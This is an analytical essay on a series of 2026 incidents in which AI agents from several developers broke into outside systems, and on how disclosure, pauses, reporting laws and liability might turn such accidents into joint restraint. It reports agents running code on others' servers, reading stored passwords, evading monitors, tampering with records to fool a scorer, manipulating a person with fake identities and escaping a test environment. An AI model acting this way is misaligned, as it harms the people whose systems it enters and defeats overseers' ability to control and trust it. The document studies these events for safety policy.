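The damage was small. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Australian portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Forlini points out that a similar attack on a bank or a hospital could be more serious. She is treating the accident as a disaster that almost happened, the interpretation that made people more cautious in the near-miss experiments.

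### How the accidents became known

Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face break-in because its effects reached them, as Sweden learned of Chernobyl. The day after Hugging Face reported the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether the intruders had touched its data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it traced the break-in to its own agents. Tom's Hardware counted ten days between the break-in and OpenAI telling Hugging Face who was responsible, and for most of that time OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved.

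OpenAI had the evidence in its logs but had not understood it, unlike the developers in the disclosure models. Axios reports that one OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The managers who handled a related failure on 5 July did not know what the message board meant. Warnings also failed to reach the right people before the accident at Three Mile Island.

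Other developers disclosed accidents soon after OpenAI did. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and announced its three break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta followed within a week. A possible explanation from disclosure theory is that silence had become more suspicious. Before July, outsiders had little idea that AI companies might have records of such accidents, so a company could stay silent without arousing suspicion. In Jung and Kwon's model, a developer hides 47% of its records if outsiders think there is a 20% chance that it has one, but only 31% if they think the chance is 80%.

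Anthropic's announcement also gave outsiders a more specific clue about who else might have had an accident, if they knew the other clients of a start-up called Irregular. Irregular had run the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models broke into other organisations, and its spokesperson said that Meta's accident involved the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's break-ins nevertheless became public 50 days after Anthropic's, and only because a newspaper asked. If Google had known about them all summer, it would have been concealing them, but the Associated Press does not say when Google found out.

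The Associated Press timeline describes ten episodes, counting two on the same day separately. In five, the developer was the first to tell the public. In the others, the news came from the victim, a journalist's questions or Transluce, a research lab that traces AI agents' activity. Transluce could not confidently attribute one of these, an apparent attempt to hack a Canadian government site, to OpenAI. All the developers in the timeline are American. Chinese developers may have had no such accidents or may not have disclosed them.

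Disclosure theory predicts that developers will hide their worst accidents, and the record only partly fits this prediction. Anthropic volunteered one of the most worrying cases in October, when it reported that its model Mythos 5 had used fake identities to pressure a real person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. But nobody can compare the disclosed accidents with those that stayed hidden. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each organisation knows about its own case, but most of these cases are not common knowledge among OpenAI's rivals.

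Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details about the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) said that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research would study how the models had behaved. OpenAI's 37-page report and the 91-page outside report both appeared on 26 August.

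OpenAI's summary of the incident emphasised agents looking for answers to their test questions. Outside researchers at METR and Redwood, who had about 1,300 agent transcripts, concluded that the agents attacked for a different reason. The agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, including by tampering with records of their own actions. This bears on the earlier disagreement over misalignment and containment, because a sceptic who found Anthropic's open records reassuring could not take the same reassurance from these agents' records.

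However, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their study did not cover the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June. OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. It did acknowledge in its report that one training run had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. This admission is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company.

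### Did anyone's beliefs change?

Only one set of polls allows a comparison over time. In a September Reuters/Ipsos survey, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March.

This is weak evidence. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, chance alone would produce a difference of three or more points more than 10% of the time. The August poll also came after the Hugging Face break-in, so the increase between the polls cannot show people's first reaction to it. Between the two polls, several company leaders called for a slowdown, and a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction.

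Other surveys found widespread concern but cannot show whether the accidents caused it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% bad. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October survey in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

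The race depends on what developers and governments believe, but neither group has published estimates of the risk from both before and after the accidents. OpenAI came closest to saying its beliefs had changed when it described a "warning shot". But the company said the accident was evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", which leaves open whether it now thinks a catastrophe is more likely with safeguards in place. The Reuters/Ipsos report also quotes Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Amodei and Musk had already given probabilities at least that high for a similar outcome, so Hubinger's figure is not evidence that anyone became more worried.

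The accidents at three of the companies should have changed beliefs about the models more than beliefs about how well the industry contains them. Irregular ran the tests at all three, so their accidents are little more evidence about containment than one accident would be. They are better evidence about the models, because the three companies had trained them separately and all of the models attacked real systems when they got the chance.

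In October, Anthropic disclosed that it had told Mythos 5 it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, and had still found it very difficult to turn the model away from its attack. A model that had only misunderstood its situation should have stopped when told this. A developer that had dismissed the July accidents as badly configured tests therefore had more reason to worry after the disclosure, although Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

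Faster progress in AI alone could explain much of the alarm. In an interview with Fortune (2026) the day after OpenAI's admission, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the break-in alone would lead to regulation. He thought American policymakers had already become alarmed when Anthropic's Mythos was found to be able to find weaknesses in most of the world's digital infrastructure. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face hack was new, and asks why people noticed this one.

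Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave two reasons for starting to rewrite its main safety document: the break-in, and its finding that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused some work immediately after the break-in and announced its concern about Astra only in August, so the break-in probably caused the first pause. Either the break-in or the concern about Astra could have caused the stricter rules that followed.

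### Pauses by single firms

OpenAI's first pause was partial. The company stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code, and it halted some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training runs were still on hold, but smaller ones had continued. By early September, OpenAI had restarted the largest run and begun to release Astra.

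The second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, and it repaired the several they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

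OpenAI told the public this only on 23 October. For 22 days, a rival that slowed down because it thought OpenAI was still holding back would have been mistaken. Such delays make joint restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI may have had a good reason to wait, because its agents had found flaws in other companies' software, including a widely used compression tool, and the makers needed time to fix them.

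On 28 September, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. This was the most expensive kind of restraint for the company, because a finished model could have been earning money. But the safety benefit was limited, because a company can keep training and testing a model it has not released. The break-ins at Hugging Face, and at the organisations that Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models attacked, all happened during training or testing.

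Anthropic, too, said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

Each of these pauses benefited the company that paused. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents had also broken into OpenAI itself and read 956 stored passwords and other secrets. A company in that position has reason to stop and repair its systems even if it thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely and expects its rivals to race. The pauses therefore don't show that the perceived danger had passed a threshold at which restraint becomes worthwhile.

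They resemble the pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI says it will slow the growth of capabilities when necessary to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. But OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough, whereas firms in the model cannot choose when safety has caught up.

OpenAI has a poor record of judging whether its repairs have worked. It rebuilt the system that its agents had been misusing in early July, but the agents had regained access to the internet by 8 July. After the more thorough changes of July and August, another model escaped in September. Suppose OpenAI had been 90% sure in August that its repairs had worked, and that an escape in the following weeks had a 5% chance if they had worked and a 50% chance if they hadn't. After the September escape, it should have been only 47% sure. In the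 earlier example of a repair, being 47% sure would leave about a 14.5% risk of catastrophe, compared with 4% before the accident.

On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

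OpenAI paused training twice, for a total of 25 days, and the first pause was only partial. By comparison, the binding rule in Gan's calibration adds 51 months to the transition to superhuman AI.

### Support for a joint slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slower pace, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators within each company, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments, and he immediately committed Anthropic to having the evaluators. According to ANI, an Indian news agency, Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

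Amodei and Altman had both said publicly, within days of each other, that they wanted the industry to slow down. That is close to the common knowledge that is valuable in models of coordination, but it covered only what the two men had said, and they gave up little by saying it. As in the two-developer game, even a developer that thinks danger is unlikely can sincerely support a joint slowdown and keep racing until there is one, so the endorsements don't show whether the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

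Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less enthusiastic. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns. He was in effect defending restraint by each company on its own. If the least cautious competitor sets the risk for everyone, as in Polborn's model, his doubts matter more than the others' support.

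The companies' behaviour that month looked more like racing. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The releases show that neither company was willing to hold back a finished model because a rival had stopped. They are not evidence that either took advantage of the pause, since both companies must have prepared their models long before it.

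The closest the companies came to a collective commitment was the White House accord of 29 September, which President Donald Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to NDTV Profit, the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Controls and audits could make accidents less common and easier to discover, but they would not slow a company down unless the auditors found a problem that it agreed to stop for.

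### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, have met three times since the spring. At the second meeting, in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. According to the American account, it would include a line for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The channel could be most useful for accidents like those of May and June, which stayed out of public view for months. The United States might also learn through it of any accidents in China.

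Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders and met Xi the next day. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

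The most specific result came from the American side. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that this would not affect the competition for supremacy in AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

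The accidents probably did not lead to this agreement. None of them involved a weapon, and a rule that a person must approve an attack would not have prevented any of them. In November 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face, Xi and Joe Biden, Trump's predecessor, had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement extends that idea and, like the hotline set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, does not require either side to give up a lead.

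Neither government changed its position on the pace of AI development. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), in The Epoch Times, quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate" regulation for safety, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's name for AI. Xi asked for coordination on risks but not for slower progress. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

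Bessent also used the danger to argue for speed, saying that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. This is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium. The Hugging Face break-in could support the same conclusion in China. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face first tried to use two of Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used a Chinese model instead.

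The two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The same report lists the communication on AI risks alongside tariff reductions and an extended trade truce. Both governments would have had reasons to want better relations that year even if no AI agent had escaped.

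### What else could explain the responses?

Only the first two of the five steps from an accident to joint restraint clearly happened. There were accidents, and competitors learned of at least some of them, though sometimes months late. There is little direct evidence that anyone with the power to slow the race came to think a catastrophe much more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic changed what they did for a few weeks, but they may have done so because they saw their best strategy differently or just because they needed to make repairs. By late November, no two competitors had slowed down together.

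Even the partial responses could have commercial motives. A company that has lost control of its agents would rather describe a danger common to all advanced models than a fault of its own, and OpenAI stressed that many other models would soon be as capable as its own. That claim may well be true, but it also makes OpenAI's models look capable. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) raised both possibilities two days after the company's admission. *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman was in Washington a week after the admission to press for the quick release of a model that had taken part in the break-in. He may have trusted the safeguards on the public version, but one would not expect a frightened competitor to push for a quick release.

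Fear of regulation and lawsuits could have had a similar effect. Members of Congress demanded stricter rules within a day or so of OpenAI's admission. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve its documents. Companies that pause, publish reports and sign voluntary accords may hope to avoid something stricter. This motive explains the accord better than it explains the first pause, which OpenAI began before the subpoena and while the president opposed tighter rules. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's disclosures, since a company worried mainly about regulators would have had little reason to search 141,000 test runs for break-ins that nobody had noticed.

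These explanations lead to different expectations about how the companies' restraint will change. If the accidents caused it, it should weaken once they stop and people forget them. If fear of regulation caused it, companies should relax once legislators lose interest, even if more accidents happen. If the main cause is that models are becoming more capable, companies should become more cautious with each new generation, whether or not more accidents happen.

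## Which arrangements would make an accident more likely to bring coordination?

Lawmakers have done more about concealment than about any other failure that can keep an accident from leading to joint restraint. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act all require developers to report serious accidents. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

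| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| What | Deaths and serious harm to health, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights | "Critical safety incidents" | Same as California |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
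| How fast | "Without undue delay" | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Does it become public? | No, confidentiality rules apply | Only in an anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 | Only in an anonymous yearly summary, from 2028 |

The European entries come from *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). The California entries come from AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York entries come from the State Senate's copy of that state's law. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

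The two states define a critical safety incident in the same way. The definition covers the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a loss of control over a model, if either kills or injures someone. It also covers a realised catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

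Most of the 2026 accidents probably fall outside this definition, and a law that relies mainly on casualties will miss many warning shots. Nobody was hurt in these accidents and the damage was small, so only deception could qualify. The Hugging Face agents come closest because they were trying to fool a scorer, but OpenAI would still have had to judge whether they had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

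In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's deadline of 15 days after a definite incident, but legislators won 72 hours and the "reasonable belief" standard, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The standard may matter more than the number of days. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic looked for its April break-ins only after OpenAI's revelations, so California's 15 days would not have started until then. New York's 72 hours start once a developer knows enough facts to suspect an incident, even if nobody has put them together. Neither state's reporting deadline requires a developer to search its old logs.

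The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It fines only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a developer's revenue for the year.

Even a prompt report goes only to officials. Both states let them pass it to other parts of government, but neither provides for telling competitors, who may see only an anonymous entry in a summary months later. State officials then know about the accident, but it isn't common knowledge in the industry.

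Confidentiality does give developers less to fear from reporting. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the code, developers should also keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence may otherwise be overwritten. The code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act.

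### Confidential reports and a public registry

Aviation has done more to make it safe to report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The regulator does not use the reports to punish people, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

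A similar system for AI could take reports from individual engineers. The OpenAI staff who saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May could have reported it to an outside body without first persuading their managers that it mattered. Protection from punishment would also weaken the incentive to avoid looking for faults.

Two features of aviation would be hard to copy in AI. Thousands of crews make similar mistakes, so removing the name from a report hides who filed it. There are only a handful of AI developers, so people in the industry could often guess which one had filed a report. Pilots also have nothing to gain from frightening other airlines, whereas an AI developer could benefit from frightening its rivals because it may want them to slow down.

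In October 2026, 463 experts from 34 countries proposed a more public system in an open letter reported by dpa-AFX. Developers would have to report containment failures to an international body, which would eventually publish them. Infocom, which counted 499 signatures, notes that the letter has no legal force.

This registry would include break-ins that injured nobody, and it could cover developers outside the United States and Europe. Infocom lists a case in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of a test environment and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. If Chinese and American developers each saw their rivals' models do such things, both would have better evidence of a common danger than either could get from its own accidents.

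The letter does not specify how long "eventually" is. Immediate publication could expose unrepaired security flaws, but a long delay would leave competitors unaware of the accident while they decide whether to race. The body could announce within days which company had an accident and what kind it was, and withhold technical details until the repairs were finished. Software researchers similarly often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly.

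### Investigators whom rivals can believe

A report may not convince rivals if the developer wrote it, or if the developer chose the outside investigators and limited what they examined, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. After a plane crash in the United States, by contrast, the government-funded National Transportation Safety Board decides what to examine. Engineers from the manufacturer help establish the facts, but the board writes and publishes the conclusions, and nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

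Such investigators arrive after an accident, whereas the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit would already be inside the company. How much the evaluators would help depends on the terms of their access.

Evaluators have a reason to be lenient if the developer they evaluate pays them and can dismiss them. A public body could instead pay evaluators from a levy on developers and assign them to developers itself. New York's law charges large developers for the cost of the office that receives their reports, but the state has not tried paying or assigning evaluators this way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* lists outside review of each safety plan among the original bill's requirements, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and how much those assessors were involved.

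Evaluators would also need to see unreleased models, training rewards, logs and the instructions given to agents. Evaluators who could inspect only finished products would have missed the main accidents of 2026.

Evaluators' right to publish may matter most. Suppose they would find a serious fault in 80% of dangerous models and in no benign ones. If they can always publish, a year without a warning should lower a rival's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.2%. If the developer can block half of the warnings, the estimate should fall only to 6.3%, and if it can block them all, the estimate should stay at 10%.

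Evaluators could also check a warning on rivals' behalf without revealing how capable a system is. An organisation with staff at several developers could run the same test at each and announce only where the fault appeared. It could also confirm that a developer had stopped training, or announce that it had started again. In October, OpenAI took 22 days to announce that it had restarted training.

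### Agreeing on the response in advance

Competitors who believe each other's evidence may still disagree about what it means, and alarm about the accident could fade before they resolve the disagreement. They could instead agree beforehand on what everyone will do if a particular observable event happens.

Suppose a sceptical developer and a worried one consider agreeing that both will hold back next year if an AI agent copies itself to a server outside its developer's control this year. The sceptic thinks such an escape has a 5% chance of happening, and the worried developer thinks it has a 60% chance. Both put the chance at 80% in the dangerous state and 4% in the benign one, so they differ only in how likely they think the dangerous state is. This year's systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and next year's payoffs are those of the two-developer game.

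| | Sceptic | Worried developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 5% | 60% |
| Belief in danger now | 1.3% | 74% |
| Belief in danger after the event | 21% | 98% |
| Payoff after the event, without an agreement | 7.5 | −9.8 |
| Payoff after the event, if both comply | 6 | 6 |
| Expected value of the agreement today | −0.07 | +9.5 |

Without an agreement, the worried developer would hold back after the event anyway, and the sceptic would race and earn 7.5. Complying would lower the sceptic's payoff by about 1.5, but the sceptic thinks there is only a one in twenty chance that it will have to comply, so signing lowers its expected payoff by only 0.07. The worried developer could easily make up for that, for example by sharing some of its safety tools. Both would then be better off by their own estimates, without either having to admit that the other was right.

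Once the event happens, the sceptic loses the full 1.5 by complying, about twenty times the loss it accepted when it signed. It has already received the safety tools. Its belief in danger, updated by Bayes' rule, has risen to 21%, still below the 1/3 at which it would want to match its rival's restraint. So it has a reason to break the agreement, and a developer that planned to break it from the start would have signed just as readily.

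Each side could deposit more than 1.5 with a third party and forfeit it if it races. A developer that intends to comply gives up little by doing this. Another remedy is to choose a more informative event. If the event had only a 2% chance of happening in the benign state, it would raise the sceptic's belief to 35%, and the sceptic would then prefer to hold back as long as its rival did.

### Triggers that fail

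Each side can interpret a trigger such as "a serious loss of control" after the accident, when the sceptic has most to gain from a narrow reading. California's phrase about materially increased risk has the same weakness. The sides would have less to argue about if the trigger were "a copy of the model's weights on a computer that its developer does not control". Agreed tests could provide other triggers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would develop benchmarks for AI risk.

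Developers may also find ways to avoid a clear trigger. If it applies only to released models, they can keep using a dangerous one internally. If it counts reported accidents, they can report fewer. Triggers based on computing power become outdated. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code expected its strictest duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

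A rival could also trigger the agreement with a false report and then race in secret while the other side held back. This would leave the sceptic with a payoff of about 2, instead of the 4 it would get if both raced. If the sceptic sees a 10% chance of this in a year when the event does not happen, its expected loss from signing rises from 0.07 to 0.26. Requiring an independent investigation before the agreement took effect would prevent this, but the competitors would keep racing until the investigation ended. They could instead agree to pause for two weeks after any credible report, and for longer only if investigators confirmed it.

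### A promise that depended on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The two-developer game shows why a company might want this exception. At a 40% probability of danger, a developer still loses by holding back alone. Rivals have reason to doubt a promise to accept that loss, and a company that admits it would not keep one is at least candid. But the exception applies in a close race, when the models described earlier suggest that developers are most tempted to neglect safety. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would have to pause, because at most one could have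 a significant lead.

It would be more useful for each developer to promise to pause if the others do and evaluators confirm it, since all of them can meet that condition at once. The Montreal Protocol on ozone similarly took effect only once at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances, had ratified it, so no party had to go first alone.

Anthropic's earlier promise had the advantage that no other developer had to agree to it. A conditional promise achieves nothing if one important competitor refuses to join, and the developer least worried about catastrophe is the most likely to refuse.

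### Making it less profitable to race

If racing is a developer's best choice whatever it believes about catastrophe, better information and better-designed agreements will not stop it, but changing the payoffs might. In the two-developer game, a fine of 1 for racing would lower both threshold beliefs to 25%. Developers who began with a belief of 10% would then need an accident with a likelihood ratio of just over 3, instead of 9, to make joint restraint the only equilibrium.

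In Tan's model, the damage from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy, so liability has to restore it. A planner acting for both players would count the damage to each of them, 2*D*, so Tan finds that the liability must also be at least 2*D*. In the earlier example, with *D* at 200, a liability of 400 would raise the value of AGI at which a player deploys from 12.5 to 112.5. A smaller liability can also help. If AGI is worth 30, for example, any liability above 70 would make the player wait.

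Nobody could collect the money after an existential catastrophe, so Tan wants developers to deposit it before deployment, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. The deposit could therefore be smaller than Tan's formula suggests. The formula assumes that a developer pays only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, which has a 20% chance in the example. A certain loss of 80 deters the developer as much as a 20% chance of losing 400. The deposit only deters deployment without a certificate, so the scheme depends on how reliable the certifiers are.

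Tan admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and that a developer might willingly forfeit a smaller sum to win everything. Prize-sharing addresses that temptation. The share promised to the loser must be at least:

*S** = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

With the same numbers, this share is 44%. If an accident convinced both players that *D* was 400, it would rise to 47%, so a share fixed before the accident might be too small afterwards. The required share also depends on who receives the money. Tan draws on the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for AI firms to share extreme profits with humanity. Paying a rival makes winning less attractive and losing more attractive. Paying the public has only the first effect, so the winner would have to give away 89% to get the same result.

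A court could make a company honour a promise to share the prize, but nobody could force a state that had just gained a decisive military advantage to share it. The promise is more believable if sharing starts before anyone wins, for instance if competing companies own large stakes in one another. Tan would combine sharing with monitoring, because sharing the prize weakens the temptation to sprint at the end of the race.

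### Rules that protect the leaders

Many of these arrangements could also protect the companies already in front. A new firm may not be able to afford a large deposit. Leading developers that agree to slow down together and share the prize would look much like a cartel, and might break competition law. A general pause would preserve any lead the front-runner already had.

The objection is weaker for reporting requirements. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it imposed the heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, so an exemption that protects competition now could later apply to a dangerous developer.

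The objection is strongest for liability and prize-sharing, but changing their design can address part of it. Regulators could base the deposit on how dangerous a system is, so that a start-up with a modest model would post little. They could also open the prize-sharing agreement to any developer that accepted its safety terms. If the leading companies supported strict certificates but opposed both changes, that would be good reason to suspect they cared more about limiting competition than about preventing a catastrophe.
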